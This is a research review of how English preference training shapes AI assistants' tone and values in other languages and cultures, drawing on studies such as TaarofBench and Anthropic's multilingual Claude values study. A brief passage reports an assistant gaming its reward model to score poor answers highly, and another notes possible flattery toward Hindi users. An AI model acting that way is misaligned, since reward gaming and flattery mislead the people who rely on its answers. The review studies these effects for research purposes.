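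On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude fell outside the range of national averages. Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds, which is true of averages but easy to misread. For example, Claude rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, and the highest national average was 9.02. An average reaches 10 only if every respondent answers 10, so any individual who answered 10 would also fall outside the range.

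Pourdavood then rewrote the questions as requests for advice and added a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. In three-quarters of the cases that could be compared with survey data, this did not change the position the advice implied. When it did change, the position moved towards the named country's values 60% of the time.

This evidence is mainly about values, because Pourdavood scored the position an answer supported, and an assistant can defend equality between men and women gently or bluntly. A second copy of Claude also classified how openly each answer took a side, which is closer to tone. It classified answers as directive if they gave a clear recommendation, and this applied to 80% of answers about gender and family but only 13% of those on moral questions such as abortion. The proportion of directive answers was much the same whichever country the user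 named. Claude's directness seems to have depended more on the subject than on the user's country, though a single sentence in English is a weak cue to the user's culture.

None of this shows that the constitution was responsible. Pourdavood had no version of Claude trained without it and acknowledges that pretraining and human feedback may have contributed.

### An experiment that could settle the question

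A proper test needs one base model, one set of candidate answers and several pools of annotators who differ, as far as possible, only in culture. Chooi proposes a test close to this, in which identical models start from the same demonstrations and then learn from annotators in different English-speaking populations.

Researchers could recruit annotators in Lagos, Manila, Leeds and Chicago, match them on age, education and experience with chatbots, and pay them equally well by local standards. Everyone would judge the same pairs of English answers. Some pairs would give identical facts in two tones, and the rest would be ordinary pairs that also differ in accuracy and length. The matching would be imperfect because nobody can assign culture at random, but the researchers could randomise the instructions. Giving half the annotators in each city detailed guidelines and the other half almost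 none would show how far guidelines override annotators' own norms.

The researchers would then train a reward model and an assistant on each pool's choices, keeping everything else the same. People who didn't know which pool had trained which assistant would rate the answers for directness, warmth and formality. Because two training runs can differ by chance, the researchers would also need to split each pool at random and train a separate assistant on each half. They would count differences between pools as cultural only if they were larger than those between halves of the same pool.

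Measuring annotators' choices, the reward models' scores and the assistants' tone separately would show at which step the annotators' norms stop having an effect. If the pools of annotators chose alike when answers differed only in tone, differences in their norms couldn't explain differences in the assistants' tone. If the pools chose differently but the reward models scored tone alike, other features of the answers would have obscured the norms' effect on the choices.

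The experiment would need a manageable number of comparisons. Suppose one pool of annotators chose the warmer answer 52% of the time and another 48%, a gap that training could greatly enlarge. Detecting that difference with 80% reliability takes about 2,500 independent choices per pool, and perhaps twice as many if each person makes several. At the higher figure, four pools would supply about 20,000 comparisons, roughly an eighth of the number in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset.

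## How preferences learned in English carry over to other languages

An assistant uses the same neural network to answer in English, Korean and Turkish, so training on English comparisons can change its answers in the other two languages. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. Ryan and colleagues observed some transfer when tuning improved several models' reading comprehension in languages other than English. If tone transfers too, people whose languages barely appear in the preference data could get answers in a tone that annotators rewarded in English.

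Most researchers study the broader question of whether answers in other languages get better. "Better" can mean more correct, better laid out, longer or more pleasant in tone, and these qualities may not transfer equally well. Arithmetic is the same in every language, but a form of address that matters in Korean may have no English equivalent.

### Representations shared between languages

A language model converts each passage of text into a long list of numbers, called its representation. A model pretrained on many languages tends to give a sentence and its translation partly similar representations. A reward model usually computes its score as a weighted sum of these numbers, and preference training sets the weights. Suppose, as an invented example, that English comparisons lead it to add 2 points for a correct answer and 0.5 for a warm one. If the same numbers represent warmth in Korean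 and in English, a warm Korean answer also gains about 0.5 points, although no Korean speaker has said whether they prefer warm answers.

The effect on Korean verb endings is harder to predict. The network can't learn from English comparisons which ending is right, but those comparisons could still affect the score. If the network represents formal Korean endings in partly the same way as formal English, a preference for relaxed English could lower the scores of responses that use the formal endings.

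Some evidence suggests that shared representations matter for transfer between languages. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained separate reward models on English, Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese data. They then gave each model the same passages in all five languages and measured how similar the five representations were. The English-trained reward models stayed closest to the models they started from, while Korean training made the five languages' representations most similar. Hong and colleagues conclude that English training preserves the most of what the original model had learned about other languages.

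This helps explain how an English-trained reward model can work in Korean at all, but the measurement doesn't show which qualities the languages share.

### A test across 23 languages

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, tested transfer in the assistant itself. They started with Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model that covers 23 languages and had been trained on demonstrations but not preferences. They trained separate copies on preference data in English only, in five languages, and in all 23. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each copy's answers with the original model's on 200 test prompts per language.

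The researchers also compared DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, with RLOO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm of the kind RLHF uses. RLOO reinforces an answer if it scores higher than the assistant's other answers to the same prompt.

| Preference data | DPO: wins / losses | Online training: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 43.3% / 40.6% | 46.4% / 38.9% |
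| Five languages, 50,000 prompts | 43.8% / 39.1% | 54.4% / 35.8% |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0% / 37.1% | 54.0% / 38.0% |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2% / 39.0% | 53.4% / 37.0% |

These figures are averages over all 23 languages. A win rate of 46.4% is an improvement because the trained model won more often than it lost, and the remaining comparisons were ties. When the training data was only in English, online training led by about 7 points in the other 22 languages. With five training languages, it led by 19 points in the other 18. Spreading the same number of prompts over more languages even helped English, where the lead grew from 9 points to 25.

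English preferences transferred much less well through DPO, which won 42.9% of comparisons and lost 40.9% in the 22 other languages. Chance could produce a gap that small even if all 4,400 test items were independent, and they were not, since each language used translations of the same prompts. In English, DPO led by 18.5 points and online training by only 9, so much more of the gain from online training seems to have carried over to other languages. But the English figures come from 200 prompts, and each lead has a standard error of about 6 points.

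Dang and colleagues also used different settings for the two training methods. They set the penalty constant β at 0.5 for DPO and 0.01 for online training, which left the online model much freer to move away from its starting point, and they gave the online model a learning rate ten times as high. Some of the advantage may come from these settings rather than from the training method.

### Translated prompts and answers

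Most of the 23 languages had hardly any preference data, so Dang and colleagues made their own. They machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages. For each prompt, they generated one answer in English with Cohere's Command model and translated it, then generated another directly in the target language with Command R+, a more multilingual model. They used Cohere's reward model to choose between the two.

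The training was meant to teach the assistant to avoid translationese, the stilted wording that translation often leaves behind. The reward model rejected the translated answer 91% of the time, so the data favoured text written directly in the language. But the rejected answers also came from a different model, so the training favoured whatever Command R+ usually did, including how it addressed people.

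This could create a preference that nobody expressed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Command R+ uses *vous* in 90% of its French answers and the translations use it in 60%. In pairs where the form of address differs, the answer with *vous* would win about 79% of the time. The data would then appear to show a clear French preference for *vous*, but the pattern would come from how the two sets of answers were produced.

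A simpler method is to translate both answers of an English pair and keep the original verdict. Translation usually preserves correctness, the order of the points and the use of lists, and it roughly preserves length. It does not preserve honorific level, and it can add a misleading signal. If the translator uses *vous* in one answer and *tu* in the other, the English verdict is now linked to a difference the original annotator never saw. Translation can also change politeness. For example, a direct Chinese translation made a courteous Wikipedia comment sound aggressive.

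Human editors can correct some of this. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) used machine translations corrected by a person as the preferred text and the uncorrected versions as the rejected text. In one German pair, the machine had left the English word "turncoat" untranslated, and the editor replaced it with *Verräter*, "traitor". An editor could correct a wrong form of address in the same way. But these are judgements about how to translate a given sentence, so they don't show how an assistant should answer a question. In another of the paper's examples, the preferred and rejected sentences are identical, presumably because the editor found nothing to change.

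### English-trained reward models

Developers can avoid translating answers by having the assistant write in the target language and scoring the results with an English-trained reward model. To test how well such reward models judge, Hong and colleagues machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a reward model on each version. They tested the reward models on translations of RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better.

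In every test language, the English-trained reward models scored higher on average than those trained in that language. The table gives the difference in percentage points, first for models built on Llama-3.2-3B and then for those built on Qwen2.5-3B.

| Test language | All categories | Ordinary chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3, +2.6 | +7.2, +2.0 | +6.9, +5.4 |
| Italian | +6.0, +3.2 | +7.6, +6.1 | +9.4, +3.2 |
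| Korean | +4.3, +4.3 | +0.2, +2.3 | +12.9, +12.2 |
| Chinese | +4.6, +2.8 | −14.0, −11.1 | +26.7, +16.9 |

Much of the English-trained reward models' advantage in Korean and Chinese comes from reasoning, which covers mathematics and programming. Without that category, they would trail in Chinese by about two or three points. In ordinary Chinese chat, the category where tone is most likely to matter, the Llama version was right 54.7% of the time and the reward model trained on Chinese 68.7%, when guessing would give 50%.

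The comparison is also limited because both reward models learned the same English preferences, one from the original text and the other from a machine translation. It shows that original text can be better training material than its translation, but not how either would compare with judgements by Chinese speakers on Chinese answers.

Existing reward models are less accurate outside English. Hong and colleagues tested four of them, including GPT-4o used as a judge, and found accuracies of 87% to 90% in English. Average accuracy across Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese was 10 to 15 points lower, and all four did worst in Chinese. A later benchmark, M-RewardBench (2025), covers 23 languages. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) cite it as evidence that substantial gaps remain. They report that GPT-4o scores 81.1% on it, compared with 88.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2, the newer reward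 model they chose.

Skywork was trained on English preference comparisons but is built on a multilingual base. In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues used it to train EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B. They translated 20,000 prompts into six European languages and had each model write 64 answers to each prompt. The answer Skywork scored highest became the preferred one. The rejected answer was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average, because earlier work in English had found this more useful than taking the lowest-scoring answer.

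The tuned EuroLLM beat the original in all seven languages, including English, when another language model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the judge. Its win rate ranged from 53.8% in Danish to 58.4% in Dutch. A second judge, Magistral, gave smaller margins and rated the tuned aya-3B slightly below its original in Danish and English. There was no human evaluation.

Zhang and colleagues give a reason why an English-trained reward model can be good enough for other languages. DPO depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, so if the reward model scores every Danish answer two points too low, the error cancels out. A misplaced preference for a tone would not cancel out, because it raises some Danish answers above others.

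Choosing from 64 answers could also enlarge the skew. Suppose half the answers to a prompt are warm, and the reward model gives warm answers a bonus equal to half the standard deviation of the scores without it. If those scores follow a bell curve, the preferred answer would be warm about 77% of the time and the rejected one about 26%. In pairs where only one answer was warm, the warm one would be preferred about nine times in ten. The model would still phrase the answers in its own Danish, with Danish forms of address, but the choice among them would reflect English preferences.

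An assistant can also exploit a reward model where its scores are unreliable. When Dang and colleagues trained online with 230,000 prompts in 23 languages, results got worse after half a pass through the data. They suspect the assistant had found languages and prompts for which the reward model gave high scores to poor answers.

### English instructions and answers as the reference

Some newer methods keep English text in view while judging or training the other language. One from 2025 relies on a reward hidden inside any model that has been through DPO. Rearranging the formula for the optimum of RLHF gives, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt:

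r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π₀(y))

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, started with a Llama 3 model that had been through DPO in English. They scored its answers in Spanish, Russian, German and French with a reward that was positive if the English training had made an answer more likely and negative if it had made it less likely. To calculate the reward, they paired each answer with the English version of the instruction, plus a request to reply in the target language. The best and worst of ten answers then formed a pair for further training.

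To check the pairs, the researchers had GPT-4o judge 100 in each language. It agreed with the reward on about 65% of the non-English pairs. Agreement was 56% when the instruction was in the same language as the answer, and fell to 47%, no better than guessing, when they translated the answer into English before scoring it.

A reward model trained on multilingual votes from Chatbot Arena reached 62% accuracy. Yang and colleagues present their method as more accurate, but its three-point lead could be due to chance with 400 pairs. The pairs were also those with the most extreme scores under their own reward, which probably favoured their method.

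Replacing the prompt with its English version removes information about tone. A French user can ask "can you help me" informally (*peux-tu m'aider*) or formally (*pouvez-vous m'aider*), but the English is the same for both, so the reward can't reflect whether the answer matches the user's register.

Yang and colleagues also report the average length of answers across the five test languages, which is closer to a measure of manner. English-only DPO raised the average from 898 to 1,695, probably in characters. English answers alone would have had to grow by about 4,000 to produce that change, so answers in other languages almost certainly got longer too. Their own method lengthened answers further, to 2,474 after one round without a length penalty and 2,024 with the penalty. Length alone doesn't show whether the longer answers contain more reassurance or just more steps.

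Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, published in August 2026, use English answers as the reference. Their method, cross-lingual ranking preference optimization, gives the model four answers to each prompt in the target language and trains it to rank them in this order:

1. the good answer in the target language
2. the good answer in English
3. the poor answer in the target language
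4. the poor answer in English

Mistakes that disturb the ranking more carry more weight. The ranking discourages the model from switching to English, and the model learns from the English pair which differences in quality matter.

The method helped most in languages a model handled poorly. Lee and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B after preference training with a version trained only on demonstrations. After ordinary DPO on English and translated pairs, the model won 37% of comparisons in Bengali and 47% in Swahili, so preference training made it worse. With the ranking method, it won 56% and 62%. These gains are large, but GPT-5 both translated the training answers and judged the results, so they may partly reflect a bias toward text that resembles GPT-5's own translations.

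The four answers provide only one preference judgment as evidence about tone, because the target-language pair is a translation of the English pair. A language model made that judgment, since the pairs come from UltraFeedback.

### When another language transfers better

English is not always the best language to train a model in. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, August 2026) trained nine models on mathematics and logic puzzles in 11 languages, one language at a time. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. A program checks the answers, so the training uses no preference data.

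The main comparison varied the language of the training puzzles but rewarded every model for reasoning in English. Accuracy in French rose by 25.6 percentage points after training on French puzzles, 24.6 after Spanish ones and 21.8 after English ones. Korean was not a training language, but accuracy in Korean rose by 26.3 points after training on Japanese puzzles and 23.5 after English ones. Accuracy in Swahili rose by 32.2 points after training on Swahili puzzles, 20.5 after Telugu ones and only 17.3 after English ones.

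Still, models generally scored a few points higher when the researchers rewarded them for reasoning in English instead of the puzzle's own language, and several became much worse at difficult mathematics when trained without English prompts. The researchers ran each combination of model and language only once, so small differences between languages may not be reliable.

These results weaken the case for writing training prompts in English by default, but they don't directly measure tone, since a numerical answer can be correct regardless of how politely the assistant gives it. They do raise the possibility that related or neighbouring languages would also be better sources for tone. Japanese comparisons might teach a model more about Korean speech levels than English ones could, though Japanese and Korean mark politeness differently and Dobler and colleagues excluded open-ended tasks.

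### Why translated benchmarks cannot test tone

Together, the transfer studies are reasonable evidence that English preferences improve general quality in many other languages, and more cheaply than collecting new judgements. But Dang and colleagues' results are evidence against relying on English preferences alone, because five languages did better than English alone with the same number of prompts. The case for relying on English alone is even weaker for tone, because of how researchers test.

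A translated benchmark keeps the English annotators' judgments about which answer is better. Suppose a benchmark translated into Korean contains 100 pairs of answers. In 90 pairs, everyone agrees that one answer is more accurate. The other ten differ only in tone, and Korean speakers would prefer the other answer in six of them. A reward model that matched Korean speakers perfectly would score 94%, while one that matched the English annotators perfectly would score 100%, so a developer choosing by score would pick the model that misjudges which tone Korean speakers prefer.

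Tests of whole assistants have a similar weakness. Dang and colleagues chose prompts without cultural references, which makes languages easier to compare but removes many situations in which tone would vary. Language models then judged the answers, and these models' preferences may come largely from English. Before training, Dang and colleagues compared their reward model with GPT-4-Turbo and found 87% agreement across the 23 languages. This shows that the two models apply much the same standard, but not whether speakers of those languages share it.

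| Study | What English supplied | What judged the results | Measure nearest to tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Prompts and the translated answers | GPT-4-Turbo | Overall win rate |
| Hong and colleagues | All the comparisons | Verdicts carried over from English | Accuracy on chat |
| Yang and colleagues | Instructions and the reward | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Length of answers |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Sentences to translate | Mainly GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o | Fluency, within an overall score |
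| Zhang and colleagues | Prompts and the reward model's preferences | Qwen3.6 and Magistral | Win rate on creative writing |
| Lee and colleagues | Original answers and verdicts | GPT-5 | Overall win rate |
| Dobler and colleagues | The reasoning language rewarded in most runs | Automatic checks | None |

None of the seven studies measured politeness, directness, warmth or formality. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss whether an answer suits a language's characteristics or cultural context, and Yang and colleagues leave cultural alignment to future work. A higher win rate in Korean therefore doesn't show whether the tone changed or whether Korean speakers like it. Comparing what assistants write in different languages and collecting preferences from native speakers can help answer these questions.

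Researchers could test transfer directly without any Korean preference data. They could write pairs of English answers that give the same facts, one in a warmer tone and one in a plainer tone, then train one copy of a model to prefer the warmer answers and another to prefer the plainer ones. Korean speakers who didn't know which copy was which would rate the warmth of both copies' Korean answers, and a program would count the verb endings, which mark politeness and formality in Korean. If the first copy sounded warmer in Korean, the English preference would have carried over. A difference in the endings would show that the preference had also affected a grammatical choice that English doesn't have.

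## How assistants sound in languages other than English

An assistant trained mostly on English comparisons might keep an English manner in Persian or Japanese, writing correct Persian but accepting, refusing and praising as an English speaker would. Or it might follow the norms of the language it is using. The base model learned Persian from text that Persian speakers wrote, so a question in Persian may lead it to answer in their manner, regardless of what annotators preferred in English.

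When someone makes the same request in another language, the first prediction is that only the assistant's words should change, while the second is that its manner should also move towards that of native speakers. The direction of the change matters. An assistant could also sound different in Hindi simply because its training worked less well in that language, which would support neither prediction.

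Early evidence favoured the first prediction. In a 2023 study of emotion, Havaldar and colleagues reported that ChatGPT reflected Western norms even when it answered in other languages. Developers have since replaced the models of that time, and later studies have found more mixed results.

### Persian offers that nobody should accept at once

An Iranian taxi driver who tells a passenger "be my guest this time" usually expects to be paid. The offer is taarof, the Persian ritual of offers and refusals, and the passenger should insist on paying. A passenger who thanks the driver warmly and gets out without paying is being polite by English standards but has misunderstood the offer.

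In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) turned such situations into a test called TaarofBench. They wrote 150 short scenes based on academic and cultural sources, and GPT-4 produced two variations of each, for a total of 450. Five native speakers reviewed them all. About 70% of the scenes call for taarof. In the others, taarof would be out of place, as when an employee offers the chief executive a traditional tea from home and a refusal could seem disrespectful.

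Each prompt describes a place in Iran, gives the model and the user their roles, and asks the model for its next line. GPT-4 then judges whether that line meets a written expectation, such as "decline at first". The researchers labelled 50 answers themselves and agreed with GPT-4 on 94% of them.

They tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the small Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of that Llama model trained further on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenes to 33 people in three groups of 11. One group was heritage speakers, people of Iranian background who grew up with some Persian but mostly in another culture.

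| Who answered, in English | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

When prompted in English, the models behaved much like people who had never learned the custom. The groups of people are small, but that doesn't explain a gap of 40 points between native speakers and non-Iranians. The right-hand column is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because anyone who takes every offer at face value will do well on scenes where acceptance is the right answer.

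Most of the models' mistakes were polite. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's answers polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations where taarof was called for. A developer who checked only for general politeness would have found little to correct. In one scene, a co-worker offers to share some lunch, and Llama 3 thanks him and says it would love to try some. In another, a fellow student praises its handwriting, and it explains how hard it has been practising instead of playing down the compliment.

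The models did best in scenes about gifts and worst in scenes about requests and compliments. Gohari Sadr and colleagues suggest that gifts were easier because people are also expected to refuse a gift at first in Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette, so the pattern is more common in training text.

The researchers also wrote 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in one person's gender, with the same behaviour expected in both. GPT-4o behaved as expected 43.6% of the time when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar gap. The models often explained their responses with stereotypes, even when the response itself was correct. GPT-4o turned down a woman's offer of lunch, saying that sharing food would be inappropriate in Iran "given our genders". Declining at first is good taarof, but that explanation is likely to offend.

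### The same scenes in Persian

When the researchers translated the scenes into Persian, every model did better where taarof was expected.

| Model | Gain from a Persian prompt | Effect of removing "in Iran" from the English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +33.1 points | Minimal |
| DeepSeek V3 | +32.0 points | Minimal |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +25.2 points | Minimal |
| Llama 3 8B | +12.8 points | −11.7 points |
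| Dorna | +11.0 points | −4.5 points |

DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, closing about 70% of the gap with native speakers, while Llama 3 closed about a third. This fits the second prediction. The larger models evidently contained some knowledge of taarof that English prompts did not bring out, even when the scene was explicitly set in Iran.

The language of the prompt influenced these larger models far more than the name of the country did. Similarly, in Pourdavood's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, adding an English sentence that named the user's country usually left the position of the advice unchanged. An Iranian who writes to an assistant in English may therefore get the manner it uses in English, even after explaining where they live.

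Dorna, which had more training on Persian, gained slightly less than the Llama model it was built from and ended up at about 52%, compared with 54% or 55%. Gohari Sadr and colleagues conclude that general training on a language may not teach behaviour like taarof. The gains come only from scenes that call for taarof. A model that became more hesitant about everything in Persian would also score higher on those scenes, so the gains are better evidence that the models' manner changed than that they learned when to use it.

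### Teaching a model taarof

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also tried to teach Llama 3 8B the custom in three ways. The simplest was to put 12 examples in the prompt, one for each topic in the benchmark. The other two were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated the appropriate answers, and DPO. Both used 532 labelled answers to the training scenes, some from the five models and some written by GPT-4 and filtered by hand. The researchers then tested the model on 105 scenes held out of training.

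| Llama 3 8B | Taarof expected | Taarof not expected | All test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% | 43.8% |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% | 63.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |

The dash marks a figure that the researchers' account of the 12-example test does not include.

In scenes where taarof was expected, DPO brought a small model close to the native speakers' 81.8%, although those speakers answered a different selection of scenes. Twelve examples in the prompt helped about as much as supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the model already had part of the knowledge and only needed prompting to use it. The model seems to have memorised a good deal during supervised fine-tuning, since it then scored 95.0% on its training scenes and 63.8% on new ones.

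The improvement on scenes that don't call for taarof is less certain. Judging from the percentages, only 27 of the test scenes were of this kind, so DPO's gain there was two more correct answers. Still, there is no sign that the model had learned to refuse everything. GPT-4 both wrote some of the training answers and judged the results, which may have helped the trained models. The test scenes also draw on the same list of customs as the training scenes, so a high score shows that the model could apply a familiar rule in a new setting.

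Even after training, the model missed the less formulaic cases. In one, it played a grandson whose grandfather asked what he thought of a holiday destination. The model suggested the Caspian Sea, when a grandson should first hold back and let his elders decide.

How far these results apply to an assistant's tone is debatable. The models were playing Iranians in a scene, not helping Iranian users, and a model can write an unconvincing taxi passenger and still explain a tax form in a suitable manner. Much of the benchmark also concerns what a speaker does, such as accepting or declining, more than how they phrase it, and getting that right takes cultural knowledge. The scenes closest to an assistant's ordinary work involve compliments, requests and unwelcome opinions, because users praise assistants and ask them what they think.

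### An American email in Japanese

Translation makes phrasing easier to study because the content should stay the same. For *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had American employees of a technology company write five emails to a supervisor: requesting a deadline extension, declining an evening event, disagreeing with a timeline, apologising for wrong data and giving thanks for an approval. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of early 2025, translated each email into Japanese under three prompts. The first was a plain translation request. The second added that a subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor and that the tone should be suitably polite. The third also explained Japanese business etiquette, including forms of address, honorifics and the habit of avoiding direct refusals.

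A Japanese research assistant coded the phrasing of every version. Fifty native speakers recruited online then rated all 15 translations from 1 to 7 on how appropriate their politeness, directness and formality were.

| Feature, counted over five emails | English original | Translation only | Reader named | Etiquette explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording centred on the speaker ("I") | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
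| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Honorific passive | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Intensifiers, mainly of thanks or apology | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating | – | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |

The first names under the third prompt are there because the sender signed with a full name, as Japanese etiquette requires.

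With no guidance, GPT-4.5 dropped the constant "I" of the originals and used honorific verb forms, as is normal in written Japanese. But it still addressed the supervisor by first name, as Americans often do, adding only the respectful suffix *-san* or *-sama*. It also kept lines that thanked the supervisor in advance for agreeing, which disappeared under the other two prompts. The forms of address, the amount of apology and the assumptions in the text largely stayed American until the prompt mentioned the reader.

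Directness changed only slightly and inconsistently across the prompts, even when the instructions said that Japanese communication is often indirect. Tenzer and colleagues had expected the translations to become steadily less direct. However, the five emails contain too few requests and refusals to rule out a modest effect.

Japanese readers noticed the differences but did not find the plain translations rude, rating them 5.52 on average, well above the midpoint of the scale. Explaining the etiquette raised the average by 0.31 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.52), a little over a third of a standard deviation. Most of the gain came from naming the reader, and the further gain from the etiquette rules could be due to chance. The study had no emails by Japanese employees for comparison, so it doesn't show how far the best translations fell short of what a native speaker would write.

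The adapted versions sometimes changed the content as well as the tone. In the original request for an extension, the American writer says a colleague's dashboard has not been updated. Under the third prompt, GPT-4.5 added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". A Japanese supervisor might take this as ordinary modesty, but the sender, who cannot read it, has accepted blame for someone else's delay.

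A translator starts from an American text and is expected to stay faithful to it, which favours the first prediction, whereas an assistant answering a Japanese question in Japanese has no such text. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which features change easily than about how much of an English manner Japanese users encounter in practice.

### Claude in 20 languages

The largest study of an assistant in use is *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic. It covers 309,815 anonymised conversations on Claude.ai, divided equally among 20 languages and three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7). Each involved a subjective task, such as deciding whether to take a new job. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the conversations took place over two weeks in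 May.

The researchers began with 3,307 values that an earlier study had identified in Claude's answers and grouped them by hand into 339. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. A statistical method found which ones tend to appear together and arranged them along four axes:

- Deference or caution: going along with what the user wants, or guarding against risk.
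- Warmth or rigour: encouragement and positive framing, or accuracy and precision.
- Depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candour or execution: stating uncertainty and limits, or delivering a polished result.

Anthropic describes all of these as values, but warmth and brevity are largely matters of tone. The second axis mixes content and tone, since an answer can become more "rigorous" by correcting a mistake or by dropping the encouragement.

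Users of different languages may ask for different things, so the researchers adjusted for each conversation's task, topic and the values the user expressed. After that adjustment, Claude leaned furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, with polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. It leaned furthest towards rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic, most cautious in English, most candid in Dutch and most focused on execution in Indonesian.

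This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the first prediction. If Claude had the same English manner in every language, Hindi speakers would not get a warmer reply to the same kind of request. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is, which could cost one of them money if the business is going to fail.

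The four axes together capture 15% of the variation that remains between conversations after the adjustments, and language can account for only part of that 15%. For a sense of scale, Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth by 0.17 standard deviations and Opus 4.6 towards rigour by 0.10. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random Sonnet conversation would be warmer than a random Opus one about 58% of the time. With some 15,500 conversations per language, the study could detect much smaller gaps between languages. It would probably detect a gap of 0.03 standard deviations, even though a random conversation in the warmer language would then be the warmer one only about 51% of the time. A language's place in the ranking therefore doesn't show whether its users would notice a difference.

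The measurement may depend on language. Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, did the labelling. Writers of Hindi must choose among several forms of "you", and a model could mistake the respectful form, which is correct with a stranger, for warmth. The Decoder reports that the researchers checked for such bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule it out completely.

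### Local norms or weaker training

The differences, if real, have more than one possible explanation. Claude may have learned warmer conventions from Hindi text. It may also be copying its users' punctuation, jokes or level of formality, since the analysis adjusted for the values users expressed but not for these features. Anthropic doesn't know the cause, but suggests a third possibility: training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data. If so, Claude's intended character would be strongest in English and weaker in other languages.

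The third explanation fits some of the results well. Russian is much more common on the web than Hindi or Arabic, and responses in Russian are the ones that resemble those in English. Refusals show a similar pattern, although they are decisions about content rather than tone. According to the magazine The Argument, AI systems often turned down borderline requests in English and French, and sometimes in Spanish, but generally answered the same requests in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese. Uneven safety training is a likelier cause than local norms of politeness, but Chinese text is plentiful, so the amount of data can't fully explain the pattern.

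Separating these explanations would require a comparison with human replies. Hindi speakers could reply to a sample of the same requests. Other Hindi speakers could then rate the warmth of those replies, Claude's Hindi replies, and Hindi translations of Claude's English replies, without knowing who wrote each one. If Claude's Hindi replies were closer in warmth to the human replies than the translations were, that would support the second prediction. If they were warmer than both, weaker training or a habit of flattery would be the better explanation.

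### How both predictions can be partly right

Under the formula for the optimum of RLHF, both the starting model and the reward can shape an assistant's answers. The starting model reflects text in the language of the conversation, while the reward may reflect preferences that annotators expressed in English. In an invented example, a model responding to an offer declines at first in 80% of its Persian answers and 20% of its English ones before preference training. English comparisons then produce a reward gap in favour of accepting that is the same in both languages.

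| Reward gap in favour of accepting (β = 0.1) | Declines at first in Persian | Declines at first in English |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.2% |

With a gap of 0.1, the model still behaves very differently in the two languages, which matches the second prediction, but English preferences have pulled its Persian answers away from Persian norms, which matches the first. With a gap of 0.5, the Persian norm has almost vanished. A visible difference between languages therefore shows only that English preferences were too weak on that particular point to erase what the model had learned from Persian text, not that they had no effect.

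This also suggests which features should survive. Honorific verb forms should, because English comparisons don't contain them, and GPT-4.5 used the Japanese ones without being told to. Praise, reassurance and thanks exist in every language and are common in English comparisons, so English preferences about them are the most likely to spread. The first names and advance thanks in the plain Japanese translations look like examples of this, though the English source text is enough to explain them. Claude's extra warmth in Hindi is harder to explain, because English preferences should have made warmth similar across languages. Either those preferences transferred poorly, or something else in Hindi conversations outweighed them.

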